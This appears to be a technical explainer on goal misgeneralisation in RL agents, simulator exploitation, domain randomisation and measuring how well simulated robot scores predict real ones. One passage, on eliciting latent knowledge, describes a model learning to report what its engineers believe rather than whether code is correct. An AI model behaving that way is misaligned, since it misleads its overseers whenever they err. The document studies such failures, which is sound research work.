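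Selecting mazes where the agent's return is low doesn't require knowing the best return, but in Cheese in the Corner it filled the store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the store was unsolvable in this way, compared with 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing mazes. The agents then failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Selecting for high regret avoids this because regret is zero when no policy could do better than the agent.

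### Predicting the goal from the training history

In these experiments, the researchers knew which proxy goal to look for. A training history is usually compatible with many goals, so it would help to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that fetched coloured shapes in small mazes.

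Brown and Young used 12 kinds of object, combining three colours with four shapes. They trained 12 agents on one kind each, then trained copies of these agents on a second kind, which gave 96 more agents and a total of 108. They trained a further 190 agents with a distractor, an object that earned no reward. For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 kinds of object and 276 possible pairs. They put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair.

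Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a separate score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

What the agents pursued depended partly on how easily the network learned each feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The agents' preference was strongest for crosses and weakest for black, the colour of the maze walls. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

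The other influence was earlier training. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses of a different colour still pursued blue objects and diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, training on red crosses after red diamonds mainly strengthened the agent's preference for red. Someone who inspected only the last stage of training would have expected a much stronger preference for crosses.

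Brown and Young then built a model to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. Another 57 numbers, shared by all agents, control things like how quickly each feature gains value. On training histories not used to fit it, the model had an average error of 0.153, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.207, so earlier stages matter. A version that left out the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, so including the order improves predictions little on average.

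The model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the cases used to fit it, or 79.0% after Brown and Young removed the outcome in which the agent reached neither object. These are good results for such a small model, but they come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze, and each agent was trained only once. The goals also divided neatly into colours and shapes, while many real goals don't divide so neatly.

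An earlier result from Langosco and colleagues suggests that the preference for shape is not a general rule. They trained an agent to fetch a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. A developer would need to test their own agent to know which feature it follows.

### How to run the check

The check starts with a list of rival goals that fit the training data. For example, if the delivery robot's simulator always puts a parcel box beside the correct door, "go to the right address" and "go to the door with a box" fit equally well. To find rival goals, a designer can look for features that always accompany success and for intermediate steps, such as collecting keys, that the agent might come to pursue for their own sake. If training had several stages, the list should include goals from the earlier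 ones.

The designer then builds situations in which the rival goals lead to different behaviour, such as a street where the box stands beside the wrong door. One test may leave several explanations open. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, it might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supported "move right" over "go to the wall".

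The same experiment showed that parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The algorithm also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates would therefore have suggested the wrong explanation of the agent's behaviour.

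A test also needs a baseline, since an agent can achieve the true goal by accident while pursuing another. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study of the same game, an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The ordinary agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues set their baseline by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it.

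Next, the developer estimates how often situations that distinguish the two goals occur in training and in deployment. The rarest ones take a large sample to estimate. Multiplying the situations' share in training by the typical loss in each gives the average loss from pursuing the rival goal. If that loss is 0.009 and the return varies by 0.02 from one training run to the next, the developer cannot rely on the reward to separate the two goals.

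If pursuing the proxy goal loses too little reward in training, the developer can add situations that distinguish it from the true goal. The variety of these situations matters as well as their number. Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level could collect coins anywhere. Mazes were harder. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a mix of mazes, most with the cheese in the corner and the rest with it nearby. Domain randomisation did poorly for every size of region they tried, while regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

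A search based on regret can also help when nobody has thought of the relevant proxy goal, because any goal that lowers the agent's true return in some situation produces regret there. The developer still has to check that the regret estimates are reliable, perhaps by calculating the best return exactly in a few simple cases.

### When more distinguishing situations do not help

Adding training situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal works only if the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. In a maze, the program can use the cheese's recorded position to assign the reward. In many other tasks, a person decides whether the agent did well and can be mistaken.

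Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for AI systems that answer questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose engineers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and reward it when it agrees with their own judgement. The model could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineers would think. These goals call for different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineers make such mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, every fully capable model will report the engineers' view. Adding more code with subtle bugs would then teach the wrong goal, because the engineers would reward the wrong answers.

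Even perfect feedback in training does not remove the risk. If the engineer would make mistakes on some code outside the training set, training may still produce a model that predicts the engineer's opinion. This result applies to training methods that do not favor one model over another when both are equally capable on the training situations. It does not cover methods that use other information, such as what happens inside the model.

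*CoinRun* describes an approach for cases where developers have the new situations but no reward information for them. Its agent, ACE, kept learning on test levels without that information. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, ACE went back for the coin.

Someone must also be able to generate situations that distinguish the two goals. If training contains none, PLR cannot find any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that ACCEL could still learn the right goal, but only when they let its edits change the features that separated the goals, for example by moving the cheese. That requires a simulator in which the cheese can move. The minimax regret guarantee has the same limit, because the adversary can choose only situations that the simulator can represent, and the delivery robot's simulator cannot represent broken parcels.

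## Training in simulation without rewarding the simulator's errors

Every simulator has errors, and training tends to reinforce behaviour that scores higher because of them, which researchers call simulator exploitation. If simulated pavement has more grip than real pavement, for example, a delivery robot that corners too fast scores higher than it should, so training favours fast cornering.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

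Simulated scores mislead even when the simulator's errors favour no particular policy. Suppose the delivery robot has two possible policies. The fast one delivers 90 parcels a day on grippy pavements and 50 on slick ones, while the slow one delivers 70 on either. The city has equal amounts of both pavements, so each policy really averages 70.

An engineer who does not know the mix of pavements builds a simulator by drawing one pavement at random. The fast policy wins with 90 if the pavement is grippy, and the slow policy wins with 70 if it is slick. The winning score averages 80, although neither policy averages more than 70. Each policy's simulated score is correct on average, and the extra 10 comes from using the same scores both to pick the winner and to estimate its performance.

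Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess simulation optimisation bias and prove that it cannot be negative. Write J(θ) for the average return of a policy θ over every simulator in some range, and Ĵ(θ) for its average return over n simulators drawn at random from that range. For any policy fixed in advance, the average of Ĵ(θ) over possible draws is J(θ), so the score is unbiased. In any draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy:

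max over θ′ of Ĵ(θ′) ≥ Ĵ(θ)

Averaging both sides over possible draws gives:

E[max over θ′ of Ĵ(θ′)] ≥ J(θ)

This holds for every θ, including the truly best one, so:

bias = E[max over θ′ of Ĵ(θ′)] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0

The result is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The bias is zero only if a truly best policy also scores highest in every draw. On average, the winning policy's simulated score exceeds its true return by the bias plus its regret, which is how far its true return falls below the best policy's. This gap is usually larger than the bias alone, because the winner may not be the best policy.

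Using more simulators reduces the bias. If the engineer draws two pavements, the winner scores 90 when both are grippy, which happens a quarter of the time, and 70 otherwise. The winning score then averages 75, so the bias falls from 10 to 5.

Comparing more policies increases the upward bias in the best score. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and the simulator adds an independent error to each score, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best score will then be too high by 1.54 on average. If one unit of error is 5 parcels, the top-scoring policy will appear to deliver nearly 8 parcels more than it will. With 100 policies, the best score is too high by 2.51 units on average. Training considers far more than 100 policies, but many of them behave alike and share the same errors, so the bias grows more slowly than it would if the errors were independent.

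This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. An engineer can remove the resulting bias from the reported score by testing the winner in newly drawn simulators, but this does not reveal an error that every simulator in the range shares, such as a missing physical effect.

### Deciding when to stop training

The bias cannot be calculated directly because nobody knows the truly best policy. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the optimality gap, a candidate policy's average regret over the whole range of simulators. Their method, SPOTA, works as follows.

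1. Draw a set of random simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets. For each set, start from the candidate and train a reference policy on the new simulators.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in the simulators on which that reference trained, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. Record how much better the reference does.
4. Training is imperfect, so a reference sometimes does worse than the candidate. In that case try the other references in the same simulator, and record zero if they all do worse.
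5. Average the differences and compute an upper confidence limit by resampling them.
6. Stop if this limit is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again.

The references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison, so a large difference suggests that results still depend heavily on which simulators were drawn. Muratore and colleagues show that, in theory, the estimated gap exceeds the true gap on average by exactly the simulation optimisation bias, and that both the estimate and the bias tend to shrink as the number of simulators grows.

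SPOTA was tested on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved the simulated tasks but failed in 38 of 40 trials with the real ball and all 10 with the real pole. SPOTA's policies mostly transferred, as did those of EPOpt, which also trains on randomised simulators but lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The trials are therefore better evidence for randomisation than for the stopping rule.

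The rule also takes a lot of computation, since an engineer using ten references and five rounds would train 55 policies to get one. It assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulators, which simulation alone can't confirm. All the policies did worse than expected with the real pole, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was effects that their simulators left out, such as wear on a plastic gear.

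### A simulator that had never seen a fall

Some simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict a robot's next state, then use each prediction as input for the next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines one such simulator, the Robotic World Model, built for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. A policy trains inside it on 100 predicted steps at a time, or two seconds of motion.

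The developers released a trained model and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking in which the robot never falls. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three new simulators on this recording, and trained a policy in each. The policies' imagined returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released model.

Singh then ran the policies in a conventional physics model of the robot, built by hand in the MuJoCo physics engine. The policies from the three new simulators, which had the best imagined scores, fell in every episode. The policy from the released model fell in 10% of episodes.

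At most 0.2% of the failed policies' imagined episodes had ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the new simulators the true history leading up to a fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases. The failed policies' imagined states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' own policy. The simulators had no recorded falls to learn from, so nothing in their training taught them to score these movements badly.

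The policies still did not walk after Singh tried more data. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, some of them with heavily disturbed or random movement, and trained simulators from scratch on this data. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that missing falls caused the failure, because the simulators were trained on only a small fraction of the data and Singh later found mistakes in how they scaled their inputs.

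In the last experiment, Singh started from the released model, which did produce walking policies. He fine-tuned 18 copies on data from the physics model to match the physics in which the policies would be tested. All 18 predicted held-out motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause failure.

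Singh does not know why. One possible reason is that prediction error was measured along recorded walking, whereas a policy in training reaches states outside those recordings. Only 2 of the 18 copies improved at 100 steps, the length of the runs used in training, so the short-range scores also missed errors that build up over a run.

Singh also ran the developers' trusted policy inside each simulator and recorded how well it followed its commands there. This check ranked the original simulator and its 18 copies by the quality of their policies better than eight-step error did. However, this was a secondary result, and the check may only measure how much each copy differs from the model in which the trusted policy was trained. A team building its first simulator may also have no trusted policy.

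The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The physics model is Singh's own, no policy ran on hardware, and all 18 copies were derived from one model. Training was short, so even the best policies fell often. The audit's results show that better prediction does not always give better policies, but they don't estimate how often it fails to.

### Errors in the success test

The missing falls are a coverage error, because the simulator left out a situation that occurs in reality. A simulator can also have dynamics errors, where an action has the wrong effect, or sensing errors, where the simulated camera shows something the real one would not. Any of these errors can make a policy perform worse in reality than in simulation, even by the same measure of success.

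A simulator that gets the motion exactly right can still have an error in its success test and count something as success that would not be success in reality. In the earlier decomposition, this loss is in the second bracket, the difference between proxy and true return in deployment, so improving the physics will not remove it.

In Singh's audit, for example, nine versions of the released model were compared. Singh first scored their policies by the return that the training code calculated. Two badly damaged versions came third and fourth because their policies stood still and so never fell. Singh then replaced the return with a walking score, on which the developers' policy scores 0.942 and standing still scores 0.069.

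In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) ran into several such problems while training simulated humanoid robots to walk smoothly. They measured smoothness by joint acceleration, where less is smoother. In one long training run in MuJoCo, their method reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. When they moved the policy to IsaacLab, which uses a different physics engine, with the same body and task, the difference was about 2%, within the noise. Weighting smoothness 50 to 60 times more heavily did not restore the larger reduction.

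To find out why, Fu and colleagues retrained policies in MuJoCo with a coarser timestep, the interval at which the engine updates the physics. Joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. They explain that a foot hitting the ground causes a brief spike in force, which finer steps average out but coarser steps do not. The same penalty on joint acceleration can therefore be much more severe in one engine than in another.

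The experiment used retrained policies, so it does not show how much of the rise came from jerkier movement and how much from the measurement. Recalculating the acceleration of one fixed motion at both timesteps would help separate the two. There may also have been little gain to transfer, since the improvement across three repeat runs in MuJoCo averaged only 7.2% and was not statistically significant.

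Another, simpler error involved the reward's bonus for staying upright, which the program gave only while the robot's torso was at least 1.1 metres above the ground. Fu and colleagues reused this rule for the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid whose standing height is 0.793 metres, so it never received the bonus, however well it stood. Correcting the threshold and trying 38 settings still produced no significant gain in smoothness.

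Using an AI model to judge the result would not have been a safe alternative. Fu and colleagues used four vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to rate video clips of the robot's gait. The models rated jerkier movement higher, with an average correlation of 0.66 between rating and joint acceleration. The study took place entirely in simulation, so it does not show which measure would best predict smooth motion on a real robot.

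An engineer can look for such errors without a robot by checking whether each threshold and unit in the success test depends on the body or the physics engine. Scoring a few policies whose quality is obvious, including one that does nothing, also helps.

### Making the simulator more accurate

System identification means adjusting a simulator until it matches measurements from the real system. Engineers might move a robot's joints through a series of positions, record the response, and choose the simulator's friction and motor delay values that best reproduce it.

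Singh built a physics model by following these steps on a small scale, using a recording from another simulator instead of a real robot. Singh fitted the stiffness, damping and delay of the motors to recorded torques, then tried 108 combinations of four other constants, including ground friction. Given the recorded commands, the finished model matched the recorded motion well for about half a second but had drifted from it by two seconds. The developers' policy still fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model. A policy that keeps correcting its movements can tolerate model errors that would make a long prediction inaccurate.

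Fitting a simulator's constants to real data cannot add an effect that its equations leave out. He and Xu describe a project that replaced the motor equations in a simulator of the ANYmal robot with a neural network trained on data from real motors. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the real robot without further training, including when it had to get up after a fall. Another project used real runs of a Unitree G1 to learn a correction to the simulated actions, then fine-tuned agile whole-body movements in the corrected simulator.

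These methods need time on hardware, and their results may not carry over to a different simulator. Another drawback, according to *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020), is that a policy trained in one accurate simulator becomes more dependent on whatever errors remain, although it can perform better because it has only one set of conditions to master.

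### Randomising what remains uncertain

Domain randomisation makes the simulator's errors harder to exploit. It varies friction and other uncertain quantities between episodes, and the policy learns to maximise its average return, so a trick that works only at one exact friction value adds little to that average.

Randomisation works best on quantities that engineers cannot measure well, and it does not replace measurement. In one case cited by He and Xu, randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot. The researchers working on the robot first had to improve the motor model, then randomise only what was still uncertain.

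#### How engineers set the ranges

Engineers set most ranges by judgement and trial and error, typically starting from a measured or published value and allowing some variation around it. In one experiment by Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, the average mass of a pendulum's pole could be anywhere from 19.2 to 28.8 grams, or 20% either side of 24 grams.

Some of this work can be automated. He and Xu describe a method that widens the ranges as the policy improves. Researchers used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In DrEureka, a language model proposes both the rewards and the ranges, and the results match those of human designers. With either method, researchers cannot determine from simulation alone whether the ranges include the real robot.

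#### What too wide a range costs

The range of simulated conditions must be wide enough to include the real ones, but too wide a range makes the policy overly cautious. Suppose the delivery robot will work in a city where every pavement is grippy. If 40% of the simulated pavements are slick, the fast policy averages 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 parcels and beats the slow one's 70. If 60% are slick, the fast policy averages 66, so training selects the slow one. The robot then delivers 70 parcels a day in the real city, where the fast policy would have delivered 90.

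A policy with memory can avoid much of this loss. It could brake gently at the start of the day, measure how far it slides, and then adjust its speed accordingly for the rest of the day. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that such memory is essential to its guarantees limiting a policy's regret in the real world.

The core of their argument starts with M simulators, one of which matches reality, and a policy whose regret is at most C in each. The policy with the highest average return over the simulators must then have an average regret of at most C, so its total regret is at most M × C. Because regret cannot be negative, its regret in the simulator that matches reality cannot exceed that total.

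With a continuous range, no simulator matches reality exactly, so Chen and colleagues use the share p of simulators that are close to reality. The bound becomes C/p plus a small term for the remaining mismatch. If widening the range cuts p from 10% to 5%, C/p doubles from 10C to 20C. The bound is a worst case, and actual regret may be far lower.

For a policy with memory and a finite set of simulators, they also prove that the worst-case regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. The average loss per step therefore shrinks over a long run, because the policy has time to work out which conditions it faces. The proof assumes that the robot can always get from any state to any other within a limited average time, which is false if it can break its leg while testing the pavement.

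Training for the worst conditions instead of the average makes a policy even more cautious. EPOpt, for instance, focuses training on the simulators where the policy does worst. In the 2019 balancing experiments, Muratore and colleagues found that EPOpt performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better in difficult ones, such as low friction. That may be a good tradeoff if failures do serious damage.

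### Penalising uncertainty

A learned simulator can estimate where its own predictions are unreliable, and training can subtract a penalty there. The released version of the Robotic World Model makes five predictions of each next state and treats the disagreement between them as uncertainty. The policy's reward becomes:

reward − weight × disagreement

This keeps a policy near familiar situations only if the disagreement predicts the error well. Singh found that the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. At 100 steps, it was at least as large as the error only 4.6% of the time, compared with about 68% for a correctly sized estimate.

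No single weight can correct the estimate throughout a run, because the factor by which it is too small changes. Singh calculated that the disagreement needed multiplying by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. The estimate is too small partly because the five predictors share 89% of their parameters and so tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained networks gave estimates that were twice as well calibrated but still far too confident.

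A penalty that is too strong also causes problems. In the released model, the average disagreement was 0.46 while the developers' policy walked. In the simulators that Singh trained from scratch, it was between 1.08 and 2.04, so the same weight produced a penalty two to four times as large. In one of them, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to a single step during training. The policy had learned to end each episode immediately because the penalties for continuing to walk exceeded the rewards.

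### Training the simulator against its exploiters

Instead of keeping the policy away from a simulator's errors, designers can look for the errors that matter most and correct them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat this as a game. One player looks for the policy whose simulated return differs most from its real return, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference:

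minimise over simulators [ maximise over policies | real return − simulated return | ]

Ordinary training reduces a simulator's average prediction error. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate and still get one crucial step wrong, and a policy can then learn to repeat that step. Conversely, a simulator that ignores the static on a background television predicts the images badly but may be perfect for training a policy.

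Checking every policy to find the one with the largest difference is impractical. Dann and colleagues therefore train a critic, a function that detects where the simulator's next step differs from the real one. They prove that finding the policy with the largest difference is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the error the critic detects as the reward. The policy that earns the most reward shows where to collect more real data.

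In experiments, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The tests used a controlled two-dimensional setting, so the cost of using the method on a robot is unknown. It could be high, because the method needs real data from the situations where the simulator is most wrong, and some of those may damage the robot.

### Using real trials to set the ranges

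Real trials can also help set the ranges for domain randomisation. He and Xu describe SimOpt, a method that adjusts the ranges until simulated movements resemble those recorded on the real robot. Nobody has to measure success on the real robot, but the recordings must be informative. If a policy hardly moves the robot, for example, the recordings provide little evidence about friction.

BayRn, which Muratore and colleagues proposed in 2020, chooses the simulator's parameter ranges using only returns measured on the real robot. It trains a policy in simulators drawn from one set of ranges, then runs that policy on the robot a few times. A statistical model estimates how the real return depends on the ranges, and BayRn uses those estimates to choose the next set. The model needs about five to ten such results before its estimates are useful, and each result requires training a whole policy.

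BayRn searches for training conditions that produce good behaviour on the real robot, so the ranges it finds may not contain the robot's true mass or friction. Muratore and colleagues tested it on swinging up a pendulum and catching a ball in a cup, and used 700 real runs to compare it with other methods.

Optimistic selection can recur with BayRn, because it stops once the average return over a few real runs passes a threshold, and a policy may pass partly by luck. The engineer should run the chosen policy again and report only the new results.

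### Transfers that worked

Despite these difficulties, many policies trained in simulation work on real robots. He and Xu report several results with numbers.

- SplatSim (2025) replaces a simulator's images with reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained on these images succeeded in 86.25% of real attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.
- RialTo (2024) scans a real scene, builds a simulated copy and trains there, starting from human demonstrations. Across eight handling tasks, its success rate was more than 67 percentage points above that of a policy that only imitated demonstrations.
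- RCAN (2019) converts camera images into a standard simulated style. It grasped real objects 70% of the time with no real training, and 91% after 5,000 real grasps. Another method needed 580,000 real grasp attempts for a comparable result.

SplatSim and RCAN mainly address errors in sensing, and both left a gap that real data could reduce. The results come from different tasks, so they do not show which method is best. A survey by He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning, many of them unrelated to simulators, and found no independent replications. Only 15 of the claims came from careful comparisons that also reported how much the results varied.

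### Whether realism gets in the way of learning

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that efforts to make policies transfer can prevent them from learning well. Once a team has spent months matching one simulator to its robot, switching to another takes too much work, even if the other is better for learning. The paper also argues against heavy randomisation because it makes policies too conservative.

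Morgenstein and colleagues' main technical argument concerns large humanoid robots. A policy learns partly by trying random joint movements, and the motors respond to each command with a certain stiffness. They estimate that the stiffness needed to hold a robot up is proportional to its mass times its length. If every dimension doubles, mass rises 8-fold and the required stiffness 16-fold, but the motors' maximum torque rises only 8-fold. Random commands therefore push a large robot's motors to their limits more easily, and the policy learns little from them. Lower stiffness makes learning easier but makes the simulated robot behave unlike the real one.

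One proposal is to separate learning a gait from learning to carry it out under realistic physics. A policy first learns to walk in an idealised simulator with low stiffness and no joint friction, delays or torque limits, while a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then trains in an accurate simulator by following those predicted poses, and engineers transfer only this policy to the robot.

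Morgenstein and colleagues used this approach on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, where several of them work. They say the policy ran on the robot without further training, but they give no success rate and no comparison with a policy trained in the accurate simulator from the start. Their method still needs that simulator for its final stage, so they are arguing only for introducing realism later in training.

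## Measuring whether simulated scores predict real ones

A team may have five candidate policies and time to try only one on hardware. To know whether the simulator's scores are a good guide to that choice, the team must already have run several policies both in simulation and in reality and compared the results. One successful transfer is not enough, because it shows only that one policy worked on one robot.

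*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) traces this approach to Kadian and colleagues (2020), whose work suggested that researchers should use paired tests, not just realistic images, to decide whether to trust a simulator. SIMPLER (2024) then applied the idea to robots that handle objects.

### How to run a paired comparison

1. Choose policies that range from poor to good, and include the kinds of policy that the simulator will later be used to judge.
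2. Build matched cases, with the same objects, starting positions, instructions and test of success in both environments.
3. Run every policy on every case in both, several times if the outcome varies from run to run.
4. Compare the absolute scores, the rankings, and the conditions under which each policy fails.

Simulated trials can be matched to real ones loosely or closely. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, placed each object at 25 positions on a grid and ran every policy once per position. They matched the range of positions but not always the exact ones, so their results compare averages. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, paired each real trial with its own simulated trial, which also shows whether the simulator predicts individual outcomes. Individual outcomes are harder to predict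 because a real robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same start. They used the same random seed in both environments and averaged each simulated result over 20 starting positions within a 2-centimetre square.

The number of real runs limits what a comparison can show. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 25 runs has a standard error of 10 percentage points. A 12-point difference between two such policies could easily be due to chance.

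### Three measures of agreement

Write R for a policy's real score, S for its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ for the averages over all the policies.

*Pearson correlation* measures how close the scores come to a straight line when real scores are plotted against simulated ones:

r = Σ(R − R̄)(S − S̄) / √[Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²]

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

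*Rank correlation* (Spearman's version) is the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank, so only the order of the policies matters.

*Mean maximum rank violation* also accounts for how far apart the real scores of misordered policies are. A policy's violation is the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulated scores put on the wrong side of it. The metric averages these violations over all policies, and its best possible value is 0. If two policies tie in simulation but not in reality, the violation counts only for the one with the lower real score.

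Suppose three policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.0833 / √(0.1267 × 0.0867), or about 0.80, and the rank correlation is 0.5. The simulated scores put A and B in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 0.2, so each has a violation of 0.2, while C has none. The mean violation is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Despite the correlation of 0.80, a developer who chose the policy with the highest simulated score would deploy B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's.

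Adding a policy D that always fails in both environments raises the Pearson correlation to 0.93 and the rank correlation to 0.8, and lowers the rank violation to 0.10, but the developer would still choose B. A high correlation can come mostly from the difference between decent policies and hopeless ones. A team choosing between strong policies should also calculate how well the simulated and real scores agree for those policies alone.

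A small set of policies can also give a high correlation by chance. With three policies whose real and simulated scores are unrelated and normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 or more occurs about one time in seven.

None of the three measures checks whether simulated scores equal real ones. If every simulated score were half the real one, both correlations would be 1 and the rank violation would be 0. Such a simulator could be used to choose a policy, but not to estimate how often that policy will work for a customer.

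### What paired robot studies have found

Several recent studies use DROID, a standard set-up with one robot arm and several cameras. They mostly test vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Examples are Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T models.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes from short videos of real ones. They compared policies in six real scenes and their simulated copies, running each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in each copy. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, with a low of 0.81. On LIBERO, an older hand-built benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well on the real robot and others poorly.

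Another experiment mixed real and simulated parts to find which part of the simulator caused most of the error. When a policy received real camera images but the robot moved as it would in simulation, performance did not drop. With simulated images and real motion, performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks, so improving the simulator's images would help more than improving its physics, at least for these tasks.

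Ranawaka and colleagues developed SimFoundry, which also builds scenes from video. They compared three to five policies on each of seven tasks and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real scores, with an average rank violation of 0.018. The scores themselves sometimes differed widely. In a task that involved putting a marker in a drawer, three policies succeeded in 48%, 60% and 32% of real runs but only 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation was still 0.92, with no rank violation.

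On that task and two other long ones, Ranawaka and colleagues also started the simulation with the first step done, for example with the drawer open. The average correlation with full real runs rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The simulated success rates in the drawer task became 52%, 76% and 36%. These are much closer to the real rates, but they are for an easier task, so they do not show that the simulator had become accurate.

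*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the physics engine with a video model that predicts the next camera images from the robot's action. A language model, GPT-4o, then rated each predicted video from 0 to 5. Eight policies were run for a total of 4,186 simulated trials, starting from images recorded in RoboArena, a large benchmark that compares policies on real DROID robots. The policies' simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with their RoboArena scores. When GPT-4o could only pass or fail each video, with no partial credit, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. The comparison used each policy's overall score, so it does not show how often individual simulated and real runs had the same outcome.

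Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft or a disaster site. The simulated scores still correlated with RoboArena's at 0.970. But the RoboArena trials took place in ordinary scenes, so this result shows only that the new backgrounds barely changed the simulated scores. Robots might rank quite differently in a real disaster site.

### Whether policies fail for the same reasons

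Two simulators can rank policies about equally well but lead developers to different conclusions about what to improve. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using the same five policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The tests changed the scene's appearance, the object layout, the instruction's wording, or the object itself. The table averages results over these changes, though SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects.

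| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

REALM and VLA-Arena were equally useful for choosing the single best model. Both ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, and it was the best in reality under three of them.

To compare failures, the study calculates how sensitive each policy is to each change:

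sensitivity = (best score − score under this change) / (best score − worst score)

The best and worst scores are the policy's own, over the four kinds of change. The least damaging change therefore has a sensitivity of 0 and the most damaging a sensitivity of 1. The averages over the five policies were:

| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
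| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

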